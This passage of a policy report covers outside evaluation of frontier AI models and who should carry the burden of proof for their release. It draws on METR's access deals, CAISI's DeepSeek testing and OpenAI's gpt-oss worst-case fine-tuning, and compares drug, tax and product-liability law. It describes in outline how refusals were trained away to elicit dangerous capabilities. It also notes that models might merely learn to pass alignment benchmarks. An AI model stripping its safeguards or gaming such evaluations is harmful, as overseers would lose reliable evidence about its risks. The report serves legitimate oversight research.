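| Project | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Leave without public notice; redact or anonymise its own information; but not veto the industry-wide report | Companies removed some supporting details |
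| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | Block conclusions that depended on non-public information | METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment in high-stakes settings, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part of it | No redactions; minor changes to wording and methods |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

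A company's power to block a report can influence the report even if the company never uses that power. METR acknowledged that it needs good relationships with developers and this affected the Frontier Risk Report. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stood by its conclusions but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

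The right to leave silently is a separate problem, because another company could have joined the project, disliked METR's findings and withdrawn without readers ever knowing. METR may have needed to offer this right to get four competitors to take part in something new. A regulator could not accept such a right, because a company with bad results would have the strongest reason to leave.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review the evaluation only for confidential information. METR considered such a review reasonable and reported no attempt to influence its findings. But METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information.

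The redactions in November were more damaging. Anthropic said they protected information that could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying. But the public cannot examine the basis for METR's judgment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

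Like any other reader, a regulator that relied on METR's public report would have to trust METR, much as it would otherwise have to trust the developer. This is an improvement because METR is more independent than Anthropic, but the regulator would still know less than METR. To close that gap, it would need to see the redacted evidence, either through its own access or by compelling disclosure. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

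For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, which gave them far less to work with than the November team had. They called their own review relatively lightweight. A METR review can therefore involve anything from reading a document to spending eleven weeks with a company's data.

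Anthropic has since offered METR better terms, announcing in October "employee-like access" for a METR team that will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, which is almost exactly what outsiders cannot do according to the asymmetry argument. 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) says that six METR staff have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. These terms could test the asymmetry argument much better than the earlier projects did, though METR has had little time to use them.

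### When outsiders have the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot restrict who tests the model, how long they test it or what they say about it, but it can still keep its training data, internal results and training software private. Open-weight models therefore show what outsiders can do with complete access to a model and little help from its developer.

The US testing centre, then called CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the month the Chinese company DeepSeek released it. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommended. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

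An outsider's lower score can be a sign of under-elicitation, but the choice of tests probably explains most of this gap. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science exam, where V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a private software test that CAISI had built, V4 Pro scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which the model did badly. CAISI learned something about V4 Pro that DeepSeek's report did not show, and it did so without DeepSeek's help.

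However, CAISI was comparing models and did not try to find the most that V4 Pro could do. It gave each model similar agent software and computing budgets. The budget on its cyber benchmark was 1 million tokens by CAISI's own weighted count, whereas UK AISI found that models solved some cyber tasks only with 10 million or more. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cyber score at 32% from a subset of the tests. That score is best treated as a lower bound, although the two token counts are not directly comparable. CAISI also notes that its scores on one coding benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets.

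CAISI also combined its results into a single scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored about 460 points below GPT-5.5, so its odds of solving a typical task were about one-twelfth of GPT-5.5's. It scored about 200 points above Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, according to Digital Today. This ranking is useful for tracking international competition, but a regulator cannot use it to determine whether V4 Pro crosses a dangerous-capability threshold. That would require a team to try to make the model as dangerous as possible.

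Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger version to maximise its abilities in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

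The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. This cut refusals to almost zero and left its general abilities intact. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory procedures with errors inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

Retraining made a large difference in biology. On a long-answer test about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts' score of about 20%. The retrained version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It also scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be under its "High" threshold.

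The cyber training achieved much less. The rise in scores on professional-level challenges was small enough to be random variation, and the model failed every simulated network unless the researchers gave it hints. Fine-tuning on successful solutions and letting the model choose among several possible next steps added at most four percentage points. The model had never refused the cyber tests, so there was no refusal training to undo. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. This fits the experiments on locked models, in which fine-tuning helped mainly by removing suppression.

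OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the "High" threshold in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). SecureBio helped run four further biology tests, on which the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average. This result is slightly more worrying than those from OpenAI's own tests, but it does not contradict the advisers' conclusion, since o3 was also below the threshold.

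Nobody gave an outside team the same task and compared the results, so the study cannot show directly whether outsiders could have matched OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues say that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search. Outsiders with the weights can do both, and other researchers had already removed the safeguards from several open models. Outsiders would find it harder to match OpenAI's own training software and the data it had used to train its Deep Research product to browse the web. OpenAI also had an unreleased model that could write solutions to the cyber challenges, but those solutions did not help. OpenAI's better tools may therefore have given it only a modest lead in elicitation for this model.

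That lead could be larger for other models. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning before the study began, which probably left less room for improvement. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed some abilities because their training data was limited and their agent tools were simple. They also did not retrain the model on the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original data. OpenAI therefore did not know the upper limit of what gpt-oss could do, though it knew more than outsiders did.

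### Staff, computing power and training tools

METR's project at Anthropic used a small team despite its depth. Bot Mutiny puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for a little over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. At that rate, two such projects a year at each of six companies would take about six full-time people. UK AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, could find that many if it had access and the right expertise. The US centre probably could too, though it would have less capacity left for its other work.

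Computing power is a more serious constraint, particularly when testers have the weights. When outsiders test a closed model through an API, the developer runs the servers and can supply free tokens. Testers of an open-weight model have to provide the hardware themselves, as CAISI did for V4 Pro, so complete access can move the cost of testing from the developer to the public.

Spending $1 million to retrain a single open model, the low end of the range Wallace and colleagues assumed for an attacker, would use a tenth of the US centre's $10 million annual budget before staff costs. Spending $5 million would use half. UK AISI's £66 million a year could pay for several such studies, but it also has other work to fund. The House bill that would put the US centre into law would also authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about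 $71 million in six months, seven times the US centre's annual budget, although donors may pay that over a longer period.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from other companies but lacked the capacity to retrain each of those too, so their comparison understated what the other models could do. A regulator that wanted worst-case results for every open model near the frontier would face the same problem with far less computing power.

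Outsiders may not need their own training tools, because they could design an experiment and have the developer run it. METR did something close to this for gpt-oss when it reviewed OpenAI's methods for the retraining study. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI's model card lists which ones the company adopted and which it did not. But OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Outsiders who rely on a developer's tools also have to work within its schedule, unless a rule sets a longer one.

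Deeper access also makes testers more attractive targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A team that works with a company's training data and unreleased models needs security close to the company's own, which will take up part of any extra funding.

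More money would not solve every problem these testers faced. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, she writes, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. An outside team with complete access would face the same difficulty as the developer's own staff.

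## How does other law treat the burden when both sides can see the evidence?

Drug regulators, tax officials and injured consumers often face someone who knows more about the facts than they do. The law gives each of them a way to see that party's evidence, but the effect on the burden of proof differs:

| Field | Better-informed party | What the other side can see | What happens to the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
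| US drug approval | Manufacturer | Trial reports, underlying data, required records and samples | Stays with the manufacturer |
| US tax | Taxpayer | Records, documents, witnesses and interviews | Can move to the tax authority if the taxpayer cooperates |
| EU product liability | Manufacturer | Relevant evidence that a court orders the manufacturer to disclose | Stays with the injured person, but the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence |

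### Drugs: the burden stays despite access

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes government approval of frontier AI models, recounts how Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to refuse. In 1962 Congress gave it 180 days and required evidence of effectiveness as well.

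Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* (2011), a manufacturer's drug application must include full reports of its investigations, a description of its production methods and any samples the FDA requires. The FDA must refuse the application if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe", even if they do not show that it is dangerous either. It must also refuse if the application and anything else it knows give it too little information to judge safety. The manufacturer therefore bears the burden of proof even when the regulator has its own information.

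The manufacturer must show that a drug is effective by "substantial evidence", which means adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could responsibly conclude that the drug works as claimed. One such clinical trial can be enough if other evidence confirms it. For safety, the manufacturer must test the drug by "all methods reasonably applicable".

The FDA can check much of this evidence. It can withdraw approval if a manufacturer refuses to let it see, copy or verify required records. The U.S. Code sometimes lets the FDA rely on summaries of clinical data when a manufacturer wants approval for an additional use of a drug, but only if the manufacturer also submits all the data behind them. The FDA's *New drug and antibiotic regulations part 4* requires a manufacturer that wants a hearing to submit the protocols and raw data of the studies it relies on. With raw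 data, the FDA can repeat an analysis and reach a different conclusion.

None of this access has shifted the burden of proof. Since 2011, the U.S. Code's *New drugs* lists only two amendments to the rules for refusing approval. One changed a phrase, and the other required the FDA to weigh benefits and risks in a structured way but expressly left the criteria for approval unchanged.

The statute does not explain why the burden stays in place despite access, but the FDA's rules suggest a reason. According to the FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, clinical trials are meant to separate a drug's effect from placebo effects, biased observation and changes that would have happened anyway. Inspectors can find errors in a trial, but they cannot learn from a company's files whether a drug works if the company never ran a good trial. In one case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the FDA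 had withdrawn its approvals of a manufacturer's citrus-based drugs. The manufacturer had submitted no adequate and well-controlled studies of the drugs, and better access to its records would not have supplied them.

Another reason, suggested by the 1937 disaster, is that a company free to sell an untested drug may not test it. *Certified Safe* also gives the information gap between companies and government as a reason for approval rules. Manufacturers probably still know more about their drugs than the FDA does, but that gap cannot fully justify the drug rules, because those rules have remained in place through decades of FDA access.

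After the FDA approves a drug, it can reconsider the approval only if new evidence appears. It must withdraw approval if all the evidence together means the drug "is not shown to be safe", so it does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous.

The comparison with AI is weakest on test methods. The FDA says the features of a good trial have been developed over many years and are recognised by scientists, so a manufacturer knows roughly what it has to do. For AI models, *Certified Safe* lists creating reliable experiments as one of five major challenges for approval. If AI law copied the phrase "all methods reasonably applicable", developers and regulators could argue over whether it covered each new agent tool and training technique.

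A drug manufacturer also has to show safety only for the uses on the label, but a dangerous-capability threshold concerns what a skilled attacker could do with a model, whatever the developer intended. And the FDA can accept a drug's known risks because the drug treats a disease, while a threshold depends only on whether a model has a dangerous ability.

Another difference between drugs and AI models favours moving some of the work to the regulator. Access to a drug company's records does not let a regulator create new evidence, which can require a long trial with patients. A government laboratory with access to an AI model can create new evidence by designing a test and running it within days.

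### Tax: the burden moves in return for access

Under the U.S. Tax Court's *Rule 142*, taxpayers normally carry the burden of proof in disputes with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). *Taxpayer Bill of Rights 3* (Morris, 1999), a briefing for Congress, explains that this was justified partly because taxpayers usually control the evidence and partly because it made tax collection more efficient. The government won if the evidence was evenly balanced.

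Congress changed the burden of proof in tax cases in 1998, mainly because of political anger at the IRS. James Traficant, a congressman who had lost a Tax Court case over unreported bribes, campaigned to put the burden on the IRS for every issue (Smith 2014, *The Congressman James Traficant Memorial Code Section*). Under his bill, a taxpayer could have claimed a $5,000 donation, thrown away the receipts and left the IRS to disprove the claim. Tax experts opposed the bill, and Congress passed a much narrower rule.

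Under the U.S. Code's *26 U.S.C. § 7491*, the burden on a factual issue moves to the government if the taxpayer:

- introduces credible evidence on that issue in court;
- has met the tax code's requirements for substantiating the claim;
- has kept all the records the code requires;
- has cooperated with reasonable requests for witnesses, information, documents, meetings and interviews.

The rule covers income, estate and gift taxes, among others. Individuals of any wealth can use it, but Morris reports that corporations, trusts and partnerships worth more than $7 million cannot. Evidence is "credible" if a court, after examining it critically, could decide the issue on that evidence alone. The rule does not extend to questions that are mainly legal. Federal Tax Procedure's *Do Mixed Questions of Fact and Law Have Component Facts and Law* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the Tax Court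 refused to move the burden in a dispute over whether a transaction was a charitable gift.

If the government has reconstructed an individual's income solely from statistics about other taxpayers, it carries the burden of proof even when none of these conditions is met. It must also produce evidence to support a penalty against an individual.

Shifting the burden of proof seldom seems to decide a case. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Knudsen v. Commissioner* (2008), a couple who bred exotic animals asked the court to rule on whether the burden had shifted to the government. The court declined because the weight of the evidence favoured the government anyway. It cited several appeals courts that considered the shift relevant only when the evidence is evenly balanced. Two of those courts called such a tie a "rare event".

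One of the opinions it cited, the Eighth Circuit's *Blodgett v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2005), shows how taxpayers can fail before the burden shifts. A teacher had claimed a $38 million business loss but could not produce the records to support it, so the burden on that claim stayed with her. The appeals court thought the burden might have shifted on her claimed loss on a painting, if her testimony was credible, but it found the evidence against her on that issue overwhelming.

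In *Griffin*, an earlier case described in *Knudsen*, the outcome changed after the burden moved to the government. The Tax Court first ruled against the taxpayers and said it would have done so even if the government had carried the burden. An appeals court found the taxpayers' evidence credible and sent the case back. With the burden on the government, the Tax Court then allowed some of the deductions it had previously refused. So a judge's statement that the burden makes no difference is not always reliable.

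Smith calls the 1998 rule "largely cosmetic". By the time taxpayers have met its conditions, they have usually proved their case, and the IRS has little to say in reply. According to an abstract on TaxProf Blog, the rule "may make a difference occasionally". None of these courts or commentators says how many cases the rule has decided. A count of judgments would also miss any effect on settlements, which Morris thought the rule might encourage the IRS to offer.

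Morris also foresaw that the IRS might make more intrusive demands for information if it had to prove its case, and that trials might begin with an argument about whether the taxpayer had cooperated. A rule that rewarded AI developers for cooperating could lead to similar disputes about whether three days of testing, or an interface without fine-tuning, was enough.

A direct copy of the tax rule would help no frontier developer, because all of them are worth far more than $7 million. Congress wanted the rule to protect individuals and small businesses from a powerful agency, but the US testing centre is the smaller party when it faces a frontier company.

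Tax cases also mostly concern past events that leave records, so a taxpayer who has kept every receipt can usually show what was spent. But a developer may not know what its model can do, even with complete test records.

The finding that ties are rare may not apply to AI either. Tax courts generally ask which side's account is more likely, and judges usually lean one way. Suppose the evidence suggests an 80% chance that an AI model is below a threshold. If the regulator only has to decide which is more likely, the developer wins whoever carries the burden. But if the side with the burden has to establish its case with 95% confidence, the developer loses when it carries the burden and wins when the regulator does. Under that standard, the burden decides every case where the chance that the model is below the threshold is between 5% and 95%.

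### Product liability: withheld evidence counts against the manufacturer

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers compensation for people harmed by defective products. It applies to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service from December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adapt their laws. The 1985 directive still covers products placed on the market or put into service before that date.

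Article 10(1) leaves the burden on the injured person, who must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which partly addresses the problem of a party receiving files it cannot interpret.

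The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires a court to presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence (Article 10(2)(a)). The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption. According to the preamble, injured people are often at a significant disadvantage in obtaining and understanding information about a product, and the presumption is an incentive to disclose evidence.

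The directive also covers cases where disclosure is not enough. Article 10(4) requires a court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if the injured person shows that they are likely but would face excessive difficulty in proving them. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. National courts often require a high degree of probability, so evidence that makes a defect 60% likely might normally fail but could be enough under Article 10(4). The legislators described this rule as a way to avoid reversing the burden of proof. They evidently did not expect access to evidence to put both sides on an equal footing when the technology is complex.

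Article 4(1) counts software as a product. The preamble says this includes AI systems, whether they run on a customer's device or in the cloud, and treats their developers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity. An AI system already on the market can come under the new rules if its developer changes it substantially, for example through an update.

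A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. An AI developer might therefore avoid paying for a danger that no existing test could have found. Under a release rule that counted doubt against the developer, the lack of such a test would instead keep the model off the market.

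Product liability cases also begin with an injury, so the court has a particular event to explain. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release has no such event. Compensation would also be a poor remedy for a catastrophe, especially one that cost more than the developer could pay.

The presumption penalises a manufacturer for withholding evidence, but a developer that never ran a demanding test has no result to withhold. This gap would matter more for AI. According to the preamble, a court can make a defendant create new documents from available evidence, but the preamble does not mention new experiments. Article 10(2)(b) could partly close the gap, because it makes courts presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. If the law required certain tests before release, skipping them might trigger that presumption.

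The directive penalises defendants for their own failure to disclose evidence by presuming against them. When the White House asked developers to withhold models from UK AISI, a similar presumption would have penalised them for complying with their own government.

### What access leaves with the better-informed side

In all three fields, the better-informed party must still supply evidence. Drug manufacturers submit their trials, taxpayers must provide credible evidence before the burden of proof can shift, and manufacturers facing a plausible claim must disclose the evidence they hold. Access affects at most the burden of persuasion. These laws therefore offer little precedent for excusing AI developers from producing evidence merely because outsiders can examine their models. The comparison is imperfect because an AI testing institute can often run a missing test itself, while the IRS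 cannot recreate a lost receipt.

The timing of each decision may help explain why the burden of persuasion differs. The FDA decides before anyone can buy a drug, and a mistaken approval can injure patients. Tax and product-liability courts mostly decide who should pay for something that has already happened. Hay's argument that the burden should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does would support stricter treatment of the drug manufacturer. But three laws are too few to establish a general rule, and politics also shaped them. The drug law followed a mass poisoning, and the tax rule followed a campaign by a congressman with a grievance against the IRS.

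## If outsiders can elicit capabilities, who should lose when the result is uncertain?

A regulator with capable testers still has to decide what to do when they find nothing. The right decision depends on how likely the tests were to catch a dangerous model and how much risk the regulator will accept.

### What a clean test leaves open

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 20 in every 100 new frontier models have a dangerous capability, and that a test wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Let *p* be the share of models that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *f* the false-alarm rate. The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is:

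P(dangerous | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

A test that catches half of the 20 dangerous models misses 10. It also gives a clean result to 76 of the 80 safe models, so a model with a clean result has a 10/86, or 11.6%, chance of being dangerous. A test that catches nine in ten dangerous models misses only 2, and the chance falls to 2/78, or 2.6%.

The experiments on locked models suggest that deeper access can sometimes improve detection this much, but not reliably. Some dangerous models may also pass every test, whatever access the testers have, for instance because nobody can demonstrate the task. If 30% of dangerous models are like this, the weaker test catches half of the rest and the better test catches nine in ten. The chance that a model is dangerous after a clean result is then 14.6% with the weaker test and 8.9% with the better one.

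Now suppose that a developer may release a model only if it shows that the chance of danger is below a fixed limit:

| Test | Chance of danger after a clean result | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half | 11.6% | No release | No release |
| Catches nine in ten | 2.6% | Release | No release |
| Catches half, but 30% escape every test | 14.6% | No release | No release |
| Catches nine in ten, but 30% escape every test | 8.9% | No release | No release |

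If the regulator instead had to show that danger was more likely than not, the developer could release the model in all four cases. The choice of burden therefore changes the outcome in every case except the one where the better test meets a 5% limit and no model is undetectable. In that case, both rules allow release after a clean result. Both also block a flagged model, which has an 82% chance of being dangerous.

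Under a 5% limit, a clean result is enough if the test catches more than 80% of dangerous models. Under a 1% limit, the test has to catch more than 96%. If 30% of dangerous models escape every test, even a test that catches all the others leaves a 7.3% chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous, so no amount of access would satisfy either limit.

The starting estimate of danger matters as much as the test. If only 5 in 100 models were dangerous, the weaker test would leave a 2.7% chance of danger, about the same as the better test leaves in the original example. Developers and regulators would therefore argue about the starting estimate too, and testing the model does not settle what that estimate should have been.

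### Where the release limit comes from

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, objects that lawyers have given little justification for how strong proof has to be. He compares the question to a doctor deciding whether to operate. The doctor considers how likely the patient is to have the disease, how much surgery would help a sick patient and how much it would harm a healthy one, not just whether the disease is more than 50% likely. Kaplow thinks the comparison is fairly close for legal rules that regulate future conduct, and a release decision falls under such a rule.

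Suppose wrongly releasing a dangerous model is *H* times as bad as wrongly holding back a safe one. By Kaplow's reasoning, the regulator should allow release if the chance of danger is below 1/(1 + *H*). The limit is 5% if *H* is 19 and 1% if *H* is 99. Making the regulator prove that danger is more likely than not amounts to treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

None of this depends on who knows more about the model. High stakes alone do not justify a strict limit. Kaplow points out that multiplying the harm from both mistakes by the same factor leaves the balance between them unchanged. A developer could fairly argue that delaying a model with strong cyber-defence skills is also very harmful.

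A limit can also apply to harm instead of capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches a goal of keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. If the model has a 2.6% chance of being dangerous, the developer would also have to show that a dangerous model with its safeguards would cause such an event less than once in about 260,000 years. With the weaker test, it would have to show less than once in about 1.2 million years. Better access makes this requirement four to five times looser, but most of the assurance would still have to come from safeguards and evidence about attackers.

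### Should regulators have to prove danger once they can find it?

The argument for moving the burden to the regulator can draw on economic models of courts, but those models are not about AI, so the version here is this report's own construction. Its premise is that the developer carried the burden only because it knew more.

*Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) supports this reasoning with a formal model in which a plaintiff accuses a defendant of carelessness. Both have some basic evidence, and each may also have the rest. If neither presents the rest, the court considers who was more likely to have it and what reason that party had to hide it.

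In their numerical example, one piece of basic evidence is 0.9 times as likely after careless conduct as after careful conduct, so it slightly favours the defendant. Suppose the defendant has the remaining evidence 80% of the time and the plaintiff has it 60% of the time. The defendant's silence is then suspicious enough to raise the ratio to about 1.2, so the defendant has to prove innocence. If both are equally likely to have the evidence, their silences are equally suspicious and cancel out, so the ratio returns to 0.9 and the burden returns to the plaintiff.

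A release decision could follow the same pattern. Most models in the worked example are safe, so the basic evidence favours the developer. If outside testers can learn as much as the developer, the developer's silence is no longer a reason to presume danger. Danger is also easier to prove than safety, because one reproduced success in eliciting a dangerous capability is stronger evidence than a series of failed attempts. With the better test and no undetectable models, a regulator that had to prove danger would catch 18 of the 20 dangerous models and wrongly block 4 of the 80 safe ones, while a 1% limit with the burden on the developer would block all 80 safe models.

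This argument is good when tests catch nearly everything and a mistaken release would not be much worse than a mistaken delay. Frontier models may meet neither condition. Demougin and Fluet want rules that encourage people to take care, and they assume that mistaken verdicts are not harmful in themselves. They note that the rule would have to change if such mistakes were harmful. If a regulator with the weaker test had to prove danger, 10 dangerous models in every 100 would reach the public.

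The theoretical model also assumes that the remaining evidence exists and that someone might have it. If an AI model has an ability that nobody knows how to elicit, the regulator and the developer are equally informed only because neither knows about it. The developer is then hiding nothing by staying silent, but the AI model may still be unsafe.

### Could testing move outward while doubt stays with the developer?

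A more moderate position would divide the burdens. Outsiders would run the tests, while the developer would pay for them, disclose what it knows, and lose if the remaining chance of danger was above the limit. Schuett and colleagues come close to the idea of outside testing, since they expect governments to take over more of the work of specifying safety practices as governments gain expertise.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, while at the highest they could rule out any significant deception by it. They regard the lowest level as the best of current practice, propose the next as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors will therefore depend on honest disclosure by companies for some time, even if they run every test themselves.

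Brundage and colleagues focus on checking developers' claims, so the rule for who loses when doubt remains needs a separate justification. *Allocation of Burdens* (2018), a chapter in an evidence textbook from Carolina Academic Press, lists policy, possession of evidence and probabilities as the main reasons for placing a burden on one side. Outside access mainly changes who possesses the evidence. The release limit is based on a policy judgment about how bad each mistake would be, and access does not change that judgment.

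The main objection is that a developer could lose because someone else tested badly. Suppose its model is safe but the institute's test catches only half of dangerous models. Under a 5% limit, the developer could not release the model even after a clean result, although it could have if the institute had used a better test.

The developer should therefore be able to submit further evidence, including tests by other outside teams. A second clean result from an equally weak but independent test would lower the chance of danger from 11.6% to 6.5%, and a third would lower it to 3.5%. But if 30% of dangerous models escape every test, the chance is still 10.2% after three clean results. Extra tests help most when they look for the ability in a different way, because tests that would all miss the same models add almost nothing.

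With that safeguard, the moderate position avoids the main weakness of moving the whole burden of proof, because it does not assume that better tests are perfect. It would still block some safe models that nobody can show to be safe. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm the regulator is trying to prevent.

### Would developers still open their models without the burden?

Another constructed argument is that if the rule changed and developers no longer had to prove anything, they might have less reason to give outsiders access.

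In the worked example, the better test flags 22 of every 100 models, including 4 safe ones. Suppose the regulator has to prove danger and the developer can refuse access. If the developer refuses, the regulator has only the starting estimate of 20%, so the developer can release the model. If the developer agrees, the test has a 22% chance of stopping the release. Now suppose the developer has to show that the risk is below 5%. Without a test it cannot release the model, and with the better test it has a 78% chance of being able to.

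Placing the burden of proof on developers also encourages them to give good access. A developer gains nothing under the 5% limit from a test that catches only half of dangerous models, so it has a reason to give testers more time, share its best agent tools and allow fine-tuning until the test catches more than 80%. A legal right of access gives a weaker incentive, because officials would have to prove that three unhelpful days of access were inadequate before they could penalise the developer. If the developer had the burden of proof, the inadequate test would already count against it.

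This incentive disappears if the developer cannot meet the limit. Under a 1% limit, the developer could not release the model even with the better test, so it would gain nothing by allowing that test. The same is true under a 5% limit if 30% of dangerous models pass every test. A rule that developers cannot satisfy may lead them to spend less on testing and more on lobbying or moving elsewhere.

Past practice is also evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Developers have given METR, UK AISI and the US centre considerable access, even though no US or UK law required them to prove their models were safe. In return, Charnock and colleagues note, outside results help companies improve their safeguards. They add that better access can reduce false alarms, because testers have more context and can rerun their tests. If the false-alarm rate in the example fell from 5% to 1%, the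 test would wrongly flag about 1 safe model instead of 4.

Removing the burden of proof from developers would probably not end outside access, but a developer that suspected a problem could quietly give evaluators too little time. Regulators need some way to penalize poor access, and placing the burden of proof on developers is one of the simplest.

### Does access make the developer's burden stronger?

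Deeper access could also strengthen the case for placing the burden of proof on developers, because it lets outsiders check developers' claims. This argument relies on two 1981 results about sellers who know more than their customers.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or make a vague statement, but may not lie. If the seller says the box holds at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Any seller with apples therefore does best to reveal the number, even without competitors.

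In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product, and mentions a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator as another case. The buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information. Hiding anything would therefore make the buyer think worse of the product, so the salesman reveals everything.

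A regulator that puts the burden of proof on developers is like this sceptical buyer. Every developer except the one with the worst results would have something to gain by disclosing its results.

The results depend on several conditions, and access helps with some of them more than others.

Access to a model makes a developer's specific claims much more useful because outsiders can check them. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can easily verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A test score is like the diamond's weight if the developer states the test, checkpoint and computing budget, and outsiders can run the same test. The claim "Our model is safe" is more like the doctor's claim.

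The unravelling argument assumes that the audience can tell when someone is hiding information. In Milgrom's basic model, the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Testers cannot learn what else a developer has found from access to its model alone. They would also need internal reports, logs and interviews, such as those METR used to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Without them, Shin's objection to the argument applies, because a silent developer may know nothing.

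**The audience has time to absorb the evidence.** Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer infers that the unreported items are no better than the worst one reported. A regulator with three days to read a large safety report could face the same selection. It would need more staff and time as well as more documents.

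A developer may keep good results private to protect commercial secrets or avoid helping attackers. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure harms the party disclosing, better outside information can leave the audience worse off. A developer with good news may expect outside tests to reveal some of it anyway, and so decide that disclosing it is not worth the harm. The problem does not arise in the model when concealment is the harmful choice for the developer instead. Regulators could therefore protect confidential information, so that developers lose less by disclosing, and penalise concealment.

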